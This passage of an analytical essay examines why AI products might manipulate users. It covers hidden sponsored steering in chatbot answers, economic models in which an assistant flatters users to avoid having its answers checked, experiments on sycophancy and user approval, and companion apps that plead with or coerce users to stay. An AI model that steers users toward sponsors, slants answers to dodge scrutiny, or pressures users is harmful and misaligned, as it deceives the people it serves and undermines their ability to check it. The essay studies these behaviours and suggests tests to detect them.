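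Vaguer warnings have a mixed record. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared three groups of about 500 people who discussed policy questions with a chatbot, and found that disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent beforehand reduced persuasion. But in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the share of people choosing a promoted book was only about six percentage points lower when they got an advance warning and each promoted book had a "Sponsored" label, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. The full explanation afterwards put as many of these people off their books as it did in the groups that had seen no labels.

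A user who already suspects an assistant can protect themselves with little effort. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user's request of about thirty tokens, or word fragments, defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. But only a suspicious user is likely to type such a request, and users may not become suspicious through experience. In *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people over repeated sessions, participants came to rate AI advisers more favourably and became more willing to act on their suggestions. Users would respond this way to a good product, but also to a superficially appealing one whose faults they had not yet discovered.

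### Whether rival platforms restore discipline

The model has only one platform, and Acemoglu and colleagues leave competition to future work. Rivals should help in at least one way, because a user who asks two assistants the same question and gets different answers has some evidence immediately, without waiting for any gloss to wear off.

But competition rewards what users can see. In the example, a platform selling glossy products has fewer disappointed customers than an honest one for about the first six months. Users who try both for a quarter and keep the one that served them better will tend to keep the wrong one. Those who do find out and leave may move to a rival that also has glossy products, where they take another 13 months to find out.

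*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) cites theoretical work by Jagadeesan and colleagues in which competition between recommenders need not produce what users want. As a partial remedy, the paper describes a software agent that collects recommendations from several platforms on the user's behalf and, after each purchase, records how reliable the platform's explanation proved. Bad news about a product then also counts against the platform that recommended it, which doesn't happen in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. The agent was tested only on simulated post-purchase evaluations, and even a perfect record can include only the faults that have been discovered. Competition therefore seems likely to discipline platforms when a product's gloss wears off faster than users settle on a favourite, and to make matters worse when it doesn't.

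### Harms that may never show

The 13 months in the example depend on γ being high, so that users discover the fault within a month once the gloss has gone. If discovery took ten more years of use instead, the average time to discovery would be 132 months, and most people would have stopped using the product by then. If users stay with an assistant for two years on average and leave at a steady rate for unrelated reasons, 64% would discover the original manipulation before leaving. Only 11% would discover the one that takes longer to notice. If γ is zero, p is also zero, and reputation cannot work through users' own experience, whatever the profit margin or degree of patience.

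Steering inside an assistant's answers can come close to that. Much advice is a credence good, and a user who was steered to a decent product has nothing to complain about. The chatbots in the bookshop experiment may have achieved much of their effect by neglecting the alternatives. They attached caveats to unsponsored books or described them flatly, and wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. These two practices predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise, but the experiment did not vary them, so they may not have caused it. Steering through the choice of questions is even harder to see, and the tests in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* include cases in which the sponsored product was the best one. When a biased assistant is sometimes right for the right reasons, its user has even more trouble detecting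 the bias from its past recommendations.

Bias in medical advice is especially serious and hard for a patient to detect. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 AI models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. A patient who takes that drug and recovers slowly cannot easily tell whether the recommendation was biased, because a slow recovery has many possible causes and the patient never sees how the other drug would have worked. A researcher can easily detect the bias by running the same case with and without the advertisement.

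Users might never notice a slow loss of judgement. Suppose someone has let an assistant weigh up every contract and draft every difficult letter for three years, and has become worse at both. The decline would not become obvious at any particular moment, and they could not compare themselves with how capable they would be had they kept practising. The loss would also lower γ for every other fault in the product, because they would be worse at noticing those faults. There is little evidence that such a loss happens. *Tailored to you* measured people's willingness to rely on AI advice, and a person can rely on an adviser more without becoming less capable.

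### Whether people notice paid content

The bookshop experiment, which ran in January and February 2026, measured how well participants detected the promotion of sponsored books. The participants were American e-book readers who chose from a catalogue of 5,495 titles in one of five versions of the shop. The four chat versions used five leading models of the time. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the shop had promoted. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

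| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced 20% in the first column. The instruction to persuade had a large effect, while chat by itself had little.

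Most people who failed to identify the promoted books had noticed no bias. Among the few who noticed bias in the openly persuasive chatbot, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. The share reporting bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6% when the chatbot hid its intent. The lower figure may mostly reflect background suspicion, since the published figures imply that about one participant in ten reported bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally.

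Hiding the persuasion reduced the excess of sponsored choices over chance from 41 percentage points to 21, and it also cut the detection score by nearly half. In the deterrence condition, g and p would fall in similar proportion, so a maker tempted by open persuasion would be about equally tempted by hidden persuasion.

These rates don't translate directly into a monthly p. The participants had one session, about cheap books, and reported bias only when asked, which probably overstates what people notice unprompted. But regular users might grow warier, as Salvi and colleagues acknowledge. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes a smaller study in which 179 people did everyday online tasks without knowing that the study concerned advertising. They used one of three chatbots: an ordinary one, one that inserted undisclosed advertisements, or one that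 labelled its advertisements. The researchers concluded that people probably wouldn't notice if a chatbot slipped advertisements into its responses.

### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

The ads that major assistants openly carry are more restrained than those in the experiments. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) limits ads to the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, and requires them to be labeled and kept separate from the answer. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads, but it does not show the chats to advertisers. The rules keep ads away from health, mental health and politics, and OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

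ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly since its first American test in February. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI has also begun showing picture ads while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image, as it announced in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

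Its competitors have taken different positions. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveyed official policies in May and found that Microsoft's Copilot carried paid advertisements separate from its answers, Google sold them in its AI search, and Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of them. Google now appears to be preparing them for its Gemini app, which has more than a billion monthly users, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Horne (2026) reports in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that Google DeepMind sought an engineering director to build a system that uses several messages in a chat to pick relevant advertisements. Google later made the job title less explicit.

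The maker of an AI product could let payment influence its answers, which would technically take little more than an instruction. This would be manipulation in the sense used here, unlike a separate, labelled advertisement, which users can see and ignore. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested put the company's interests ahead of the user's in many such conflicts. In 83% of trials, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. The researchers created these conflicts themselves, so the results show how models respond to such instructions but aren't evidence that any company has given them. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

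OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust, and in August that those measures had remained strong. These results are to be expected if the answers are as independent as OpenAI states, but surveys in the first months would show equally high trust if sponsors were paying to influence the answers. In the worked example above, 97% of users have noticed nothing after a month, and their confidence is rising. Paired tests, which put the same question to an assistant with and without a sponsor, could show whether sponsorship changes the answers.

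## When the wish to look reliable produces flattery

In the deterrence condition, a firm that values its future more is always more likely to be honest. This may not hold for firms that sell advice. Users often cannot tell whether advice is honest, so they judge the adviser partly by the content of the advice. An adviser who wants to keep their trust may then give the answer that looks trustworthy instead of the true one, even if the distortion brings no other gain (g is zero).

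### Advisers who want to look good

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, contrast their model with an older one by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2006), in which a news source looks better when it agrees with its audience. Suppose the audience's first guess on yes-or-no questions is right 70% of the time. A perfect source would confirm the guess 70% of the time. An honest source that is right only 80% of the time would confirm it 62% of the time, because its mistakes contradict correct guesses more often than they support wrong ones. Contradiction is therefore weak evidence of poor quality. If the audience starts out thinking the two kinds of source are equally likely, it will put the chance that the source is perfect at 53% after a confirmation and 44% after a contradiction.

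If the audience never learns the truth, the weaker source will suppress about a fifth of its contrary findings so that it confirms the audience's guess exactly as often as a perfect source would. Each finding it suppresses is 63% likely to be right.

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considered an honest adviser who fears looking biased. His main example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. She recommends it anyway, so that the policy maker won't take her for a racist and discount her advice on other subjects. Another example is a financial adviser who may secretly want to unload surplus stock. Suppose the adviser's information is right 75% of the time, the investor thinks it 50% likely that she is honest, and a biased adviser would always say "buy". If she advises against buying, the investor knows she is honest. If she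 says "buy", his trust in her falls to 20% if the stock does badly, and to 43% even if it does well.

The honest adviser will still report good news if today's decision matters enough. With these numbers, and a biased adviser who cares equally about present and future, the honest adviser begins to hide good news once later decisions matter about 12 times as much as today's. Morris proved that if later decisions matter enough, her advice conveys no information.

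Reputation does some good in his model, because biased advisers sometimes hold back and the investor can learn whether his adviser is biased. The deterrence condition accounts for this restraint, but it leaves out that honest advisers may stay silent too. An honest shopping assistant that users suspect of taking commissions might avoid recommending a sponsored laptop even when it is the best one for them.

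*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a market in which this kind of concern for reputation destroys all the gains from trade. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) restates the example, in which half of the cars that come to a mechanic need a new engine and half need a tune-up. An honest mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a dishonest one replaces every engine. Later customers see which repairs he made but not which ones the cars needed.

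Suppose customers think it 1% likely that the mechanic is dishonest, gain $100 from the right repair and lose $200 from the wrong one. As long as an honest mechanic would do the right repair, each new engine doubles the odds that this one is dishonest. After eight engines in a row the chance is 72%, and nobody will hire him. So if he has replaced seven in a row and the next car really needs an engine, he can save his business by doing a useless tune-up, which proves that he isn't the dishonest type. Customers foresee this and stop hiring him after seven. The same reasoning then applies to the seventh engine, the sixth, and so on, until even the first customer won't hire him. A formula in Wolitzky's lecture implies that, with these payoffs, the market collapses if the discount factor is above 0.75 and customers would always hire a mechanic they knew to be honest.

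Ely and colleagues showed that letting customers learn how the repairs turned out doesn't rescue the market unless that information is perfectly accurate. A large enough share of mechanics who are honest regardless of the consequences would rescue it. Ely and Välimäki also found that the loss is avoidable when customers, too, have long-run objectives. Many people use the same assistant for months, so this kind of total collapse of trust seems unlikely for AI products, and the milder distortion in Morris's model seems more plausible.

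### An assistant that is worse than its advertising

In these older models, the chance that the audience learns the truth doesn't depend on what the adviser said. Cheng and Reshidi, economists at Florida State University, dropped that assumption. Their opening example is an assistant that tells users who hope intermittent fasting works that the evidence is encouraging, and tells users who suspect a fad that the evidence is weak. The usual explanation for such sycophancy is training on the preferences of raters and users, and Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people trust flattering models more. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, flattery can be the company's best policy even though nobody rewards agreement.

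They start from the premise that companies advertise what their models do best, such as graduate-level mathematics, and that users can infer little from this about how well a model handles tax or tenancy law. A user who asks about tenancy law therefore learns from the answer both what the model recommends and something about how reliable it is on the subject.

Suppose a landlord tells an assistant that she expects her flat to rent for $2,000 a month. The true market rent follows a normal (or Gaussian) distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of $2,000 and a standard deviation of $200. The assistant has evidence of its own, which also contains normally distributed error. Its best estimate is a weighted average of her expectation and that evidence, and the weight on the evidence is

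β = τ / (τ₀ + τ),

where τ is the precision of the evidence and τ₀ the precision of her expectation. Precision means one divided by the variance. Better evidence has a higher β. Let the company advertise a β_H of 0.8, when the model's β on rents is only 0.5 (β_L). If the evidence points to $2,400, an assistant as good as advertised would answer $2,320, and this one, if honest, would answer $2,200.

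| Standard deviation | As advertised (β = 0.8) | Actual (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Of honest answers around the user's expectation | $179 | $141 |
| Of the true rent around an honest answer | $89 | $141 |

A better assistant gives answers that are closer to the truth and surprise its users more. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's expectation than the model's best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away. If the user expects less than $2,150 and the model's best estimate is $2,200, an answer of $2,150 is sycophantic and one of $2,250 is exaggerated.

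The company commits in advance to a reporting policy, which is a rule that turns every best estimate into an answer. It cannot consider each question as it arrives, but it can shape the rule in training. The user knows the rule but not whether she is dealing with an assistant of the advertised quality. She leaves once she is sufficiently convinced that she isn't, so the company wants to keep the odds she gives to the advertised quality as high as possible. Cheng and Reshidi show that this amounts to minimising a loss with three parts:

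Loss = D(Q‖P) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α × (answer − best estimate)²] / (2v_H).

Here α is the chance that the user checks an answer, and this chance may depend on the answer. E is the average over all answers. A check reveals the true rent.

D(Q‖P) is the loss from the answers alone. It measures how far the distribution of the company's answers (Q) differs from the distribution an assistant of the advertised quality would produce (P), and it is zero if the two are identical. Answers that stay too close to users' expectations reveal that the assistant is not of the advertised quality, even if nobody checks them.

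D₀ is the average loss from one check on an honest answer. It is positive because a weaker model's honest answers tend to be farther from the truth.

The last part is the extra penalty from a check when the company has moved the answer away from the best estimate. The divisor v_H is the variance of the truth around an answer of the advertised quality, so the same distortion brings a larger penalty when the company has advertised greater accuracy.

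The formula for D₀ is

D₀ = ½ [v_L/v_H − 1 − ln(v_L/v_H)],

where v_L is the variance of the truth around the actual model's honest answers. The ratio v_L/v_H equals (1 − β_L)/(1 − β_H), which is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, in the example. D₀ is therefore ½ × (1.5 − 0.916), or about 0.29. This is the average fall in the natural logarithm of the odds, so a typical check multiplies the odds by about 0.75. A landlord who thought it 50% likely that the assistant was as good as advertised would put the chance at about 43% after one such check and at 5% after ten.

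### Why steady checking leads to exaggeration

Suppose the landlord checks a fixed share of answers, a, whatever they are. The company then cannot avoid checks by changing its answers, so the D₀ part of the loss is the same under every policy. What remains is a choice between looking like a better assistant and having a check expose the pretence. Stretching answers slightly brings a gain in proportion to the stretch, but its cost rises with the square of the stretch. Some exaggeration therefore always pays. The best policy multiplies every departure from the user's expectation by the same factor k, which solves

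1/k − (β_L/β_H) × k = a × β_L × (k − 1) / (1 − β_H).

| Share of answers the user checks | k | Answer when the best estimate is $2,200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | $2,253 |
| A quarter | 1.18 | $2,236 |
| All | 1.09 | $2,219 |

More checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. The exaggeration is the opposite of Gentzkow and Shapiro's result because the type of question is different. A weak source contradicts its audience too often on yes-or-no questions, but its honest answers to numerical questions stay too close to what the audience expected.

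### Why checking surprises leads to flattery

Now suppose the landlord accepts any figure near $2,000 and looks up comparable rents only when an answer surprises her. An answer near $2,000 then has an additional advantage for the company, because she is less likely to find out how inaccurate the assistant is. In effect, the company still imitates an assistant of the advertised quality, but it multiplies the weight of each possible answer by e^(−D₀α), which shrinks as the chance of a check rises. Surprising answers therefore lose weight, and the company's target shifts towards what the landlord expects.

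If a user checks unexpected answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, every optimal policy is sycophantic for some answers. For example, if β_L is 0.5, β_H is 0.8, and she checks practically every answer that differs noticeably from what she expected, sycophancy is certain when she checks fewer than about 19% of the answers that match her expectation.

The calculation is simplest when the advertised accuracy is close to perfect. The company then chooses the answer that minimises the chance of a check multiplied by the average squared error that a check would reveal. Say the landlord expects $2,000. She checks 10% of answers that match her expectation, and the chance of a check rises by 10 percentage points for every $100 an answer differs from it. The honest answer of $2,200 has a 30% chance of a check and an average squared error of 20,000, for a product of 6,000. An answer of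 $2,158 is less accurate, but it lowers the chance of a check to 26% and the product to about 5,600, the minimum. If the best estimate were $2,100, the company would do best to repeat the landlord's $2,000 or give an answer very close to it.

Cheng and Reshidi's own illustration uses a β_L of 0.3 and a β_H of 0.97. With those values, D₀ is about 9.6 instead of 0.29, so the company has a strong reason to avoid even occasional checks. The user never checks an answer that exactly matches her expectation and checks at most a quarter of the surprising ones. The best policy is sycophantic for about 85% of the model's assessments and exaggerates the most surprising 15%.

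The deterrence condition treated p as a fixed number that a manipulative firm could not change. Here the company can lower p by agreeing with the user. If a user starts checking more of the answers that surprise her, she raises an honest assistant's chance of exposure and can make the assistant more flattering.

### Where flattery should be worst

The model predicts how sycophancy differs between subjects, which the explanations based on training were not designed to do. Sycophancy spreads as the AI's advertised accuracy approaches perfection, because a check becomes more damaging. It fades as the AI's actual accuracy in the user's subject approaches the advertised level, because there is little left to hide. It also fades when the AI has almost no information about the subject. Its honest answers would then nearly all repeat the user's expectation, which would reveal how little information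 it has, so the company varies them. Flattery should therefore be most common in subjects where the AI is moderately accurate. A new release that improved headline scores in mathematics but not advice on contracts could make that advice more flattering.

Existing evidence fits the general idea that flattery varies by subject. Cheng and Reshidi cite Çelebi and colleagues, who found that models adopted a self-proclaimed expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. They also cite Ranaldi and Pucci, who found more sycophancy on matters of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. But training could produce the same pattern, since raters can recognise a wrong sum more easily than a wrong reading of a treaty. A better test would be to check for the predicted peak at moderate accuracy, or to measure whether flattery changes when a company advertises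 greater accuracy while the model's knowledge of the subject stays the same.

### Whether people check this way

Cheng and Reshidi assume a rule for when the user checks answers, and the direction of the distortion depends on that rule. They also show that in their model, if answers are honest, a surprising one is more likely to come from a good assistant, so a user who only wants an accurate figure has less reason to check it. Checking surprising answers makes sense if more is at stake when the answer is more surprising, as for an employee who is blamed for an error only after departing from the usual practice.

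The evidence on actual habits is mixed. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right half the time, and recorded which other websites they visited. Whether people checked depended mainly on their prior attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer. Some always checked and others never did. For the company, such a group is equivalent to one user who checks at a steady rate, so the model would predict exaggeration. But the questions were on matters such as which country has the most forest per person, where most people have no expectation for an answer to contradict. Yazan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people failed to check results that confirmed their beliefs, which is much closer to the behaviour that produces flattery.

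Survey respondents in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) described checking as a routine, and 68% said they always verify factual content. People may overstate such habits, and some of the same respondents said that particular things prompted them to check, including a chatbot that backed down too readily when they complained. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American users and found that they check selectively, depending on context. Choosing what to check by subject does not by itself encourage flattery, because someone who checks every medical answer checks welcome and unwelcome ones equally often.

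The assumption that users know the company's reporting policy is also a strong one. Companies don't publish such rules, and few users could say how often a good assistant should surprise them. A user who assumed that every assistant reports honestly would take a bolder answer as a sign of higher quality. If she never checked, the company could gain by exaggerating without limit.

The model also assumes that users' expectations are right on average, so it doesn't cover someone with a hopeless business plan who wants to hear that it is brilliant. Where nobody can check any answer, as with much praise for unpublished novels, the model predicts exaggeration. Flattery in such cases needs another explanation, and the obvious candidate is training on users' ratings.

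### Checks that reward the truth

In this model, no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy, but some come close. If the advertised β is 0.97 and the actual one is 0.5, a user who checks a random quarter of answers faces exaggeration of about 9%, and one who checks everything faces about 3%. The user has to check welcome answers as often as unwelcome ones. A patient who looks up only the alarming diagnoses gives the company a reason to reassure her, and looking up some of the reassuring ones would remove that reason.

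A user can also keep her expectation to herself. The company in the model can lean towards $2,000 only because it knows that figure, so the landlord would do better to ask what the flat would fetch without suggesting a number. The same applies when she consults a second assistant, since two assistants that have both been told the figure she hopes for may agree for that reason alone. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, consulting another AI source was associated with higher accuracy, while ordinary web searches were not.

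Makers can help by giving users evidence that they can inspect. In Morris's model, reputation can enforce honesty if the adviser can prove afterwards what she knew. Links to sources partly provide such proof, but users studied by Warren and colleagues worried about the effort of checking them and whether the sources were reliable. In an experiment by the same researchers with 5,151 people, source and confidence labels changed first impressions of a chatbot, but the effect vanished once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

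The easiest test for flattery works even if the tester doesn't know the right answer. A user, or a journalist with a few hundred questions, can ask an assistant about intermittent fasting in two separate conversations, once as an enthusiast and once as a sceptic, and compare the replies. If the assessment of the evidence changes with the questioner, at least one reply was slanted, so an assistant can't pass this test by agreeing with each user.

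## What users reward and what they punish

A company that makes a manipulative product loses business over it only if the users who are manipulated think worse of the product. In surveys, people say they value honesty. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when describing what they want from AI. But people who rate a flattering chatbot after talking to it are much less strict about honesty.

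### Flattery compared with disagreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorse something a user has done or plans to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

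The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants, and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either backed them or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved of their conduct, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels.

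Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering version. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted its competence and integrity 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions.

Participants had not noticed the flattery, and often called the chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". The experiments therefore show what a firm can gain from undetected flattery, but provide little evidence about s, the share of users who leave after exposure. Even a small effect on loyalty could matter. In the base case of the deterrence condition, a manipulative firm loses 1% of its users each month to exposure. Flattery would be profitable if it persuaded slightly more than one extra user in a hundred to stay each month, even if revenue per user did not rise.

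Some of the harm also falls on people who aren't customers. When a chatbot talks a user out of apologising to a friend, the friend loses something too but can't punish the company by cancelling a subscription.

In the third experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants do, with one that disapproved of what users had done. They did not include a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So participants preferred something like today's assistants to one that told them they were wrong, but they might still dislike an assistant more flattering than today's.

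### Ordinary flattery compared with more of it

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested that possibility. About 1,500 Americans each worked through ten of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings or estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided, either alone or after talking for about three minutes to one of two chatbots. One resembled ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help users feel confident in their leaning. The first was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. With the extra instruction, the figure was 77%.

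People liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though this last difference could be due to chance. The request had real consequences because it decided which chatbot a random 1% of participants got later. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to ask for the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o. A maker would therefore gain more goodwill from a better model than from removing the extra flattery.

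The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that ordinary flattery does much harm. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would drive them apart. The extra flattery removed nearly all of this effect. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, so they are misled only when a chatbot flatters them more than they are used to. If so, users have little reason to punish the ordinary amount, at least in decisions of this kind.

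The two experiments covered different topics and made different comparisons. Someone who invests badly because a chatbot agreed with them loses money, whereas someone who feels vindicated after a quarrel may enjoy the feeling. But the results are compatible even without that difference if people's approval rises with flattery only up to about the level of today's assistants.

Naveed and Fain found roughly this pattern when they tested four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to be objective, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no such instructions. In a standard test of factual accuracy, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

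| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with the objective version | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People clearly preferred the ordinary version to the objective one, but the differences among the other three were too small to distinguish from chance. The strongly sycophantic version gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure, yet people rated it about as highly as the ordinary one. They had no chance to notice that it was unreliable because they were discussing matters of opinion. Losing confidence in an opinion can be useful but is usually unpleasant, and it happened in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the ordinary one.

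Another 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably, so people had no better result to credit to the objective version. With only about 50 people per version, both studies could have missed modest differences. The instructions also changed the assistant's warmth, not just its readiness to agree, so people may have objected to the objective version's manner more than to its opinions.

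If approval does level off like this, a maker gains nothing by adding flattery to an ordinary assistant, so reputation isn't needed to deter it. But a maker would lose approval by removing the flattery already there. Users' ratings would then keep flattery near its present level, whether or not makers also have the strategic reasons for it that Cheng and Reshidi describe.

The market seems consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading consumer models of September 2026. Every model raised more considerations in favor of the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. All the models received the same background instructions, so the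 test is weaker evidence about finished products, where companies add their own. It also measured only the first reply to questions about economic decisions, so it would not detect a companion app becoming more clingy.

Conlon and Schwardmann take the flat trend in flattery to mean that companies already supply about as much as users want. It could also mean that companies would like to add more but fear a scandal, in which case reputation is keeping flattery from increasing but has not reduced it.

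### Whether people tire of it

Participants in these experiments talked to a chatbot for minutes, and people might see through flattery if they met it every other day. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. One group discussed personal matters with a chatbot that affirmed their views, another with a neutral chatbot, and a third with a chatbot that challenged them. A control group used no chatbot. The three chatbots had identical instructions about tone.

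Throughout the three weeks, people found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the others and felt better after talking to it. They also felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew even though the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to a close friend or relative.

The same people reported being slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those who had used the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A user who finds conversations with friends a little disappointing is unlikely to blame a chatbot for it.

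In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. The rest preferred a chatbot that was neutral or challenged them, and those who picked the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. This minority is large enough that a maker could build a business on it. But the participants had just compared the chatbots side by side, which few users of a single assistant ever do.

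Evidence from ordinary use supports this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming that the user was the victim of a conspiracy or by scripting every message to a romantic partner. Even the most common severe type, which could distort the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

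Not all of this is manipulation, since users often asked for the scripts, and Anthropic does not obviously earn more by supplying them. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The finding matters because users rate a conversation right away but often regret it only later. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages written by the AI and later regretted it, including one who protested that "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given on the day of the conversation does not capture that later regret, and makers use such ratings to train the next model.

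Even users who recognise sycophancy are divided about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concern about sycophancy in 9.5% and positive feelings about it in 10.0%. Only 1.3% reported that it had damaged the user's trust. Some users who approved of it compared it to a therapist's acceptance of a client.

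### Companions that resist a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on AI companions are the most direct test of whether pressure drives users away, because they measured both how long a manipulative reply kept people talking and whether it made them want to leave the app.

Their figure of 37% for manipulative replies to a goodbye is an average over five apps, whose rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The audit also covered a sixth app, Flourish, which produced none. Flourish supports mental wellness and operates as a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose besides profit. With Flourish included, the rate across all 1,200 farewells was 31%. Competition has evidently not forced every companion app to treat departing users the same way.

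To measure the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment (Study 4), 1,137 other people read a short exchange in which a companion from a fictional company, Companiona, gave one of these replies. They rated, on 100-point scales, whether they would consider leaving the app and whether they would warn others about it.

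| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to leave the app | Intention to warn others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Plea not to abandon the companion | 0.93 | 70.0 | 62.1 |
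| Coercive restraint ("No, you're not going") | 1.59 | 73.8 | 67.3 |

The curiosity hook kept people talking longest, for 98 seconds on average compared with 16 after the neutral reply, and it accounts for the increase of up to 14 times in engagement. Yet people who read it were no more inclined to leave the app or warn others than people who read the neutral reply. Coercive restraint kept people talking for less time than the hook did and raised the intention to leave from 46 to 74.

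People rated all five manipulative replies, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral one, so recognising a tactic does not necessarily lead to punishing it. In the deterrence condition, s would be zero for the hook, and reputation could not deter its use even for a very small gain, however often users recognised it. The difference may be due to the companion's manner, since the hook is polite and offers something, while the pleas and threats are rude. When De Freitas and colleagues examined 50 conversations that continued after the hook, every user had expressed curiosity about what the companion wanted to say, and only about 4% had reacted negatively.

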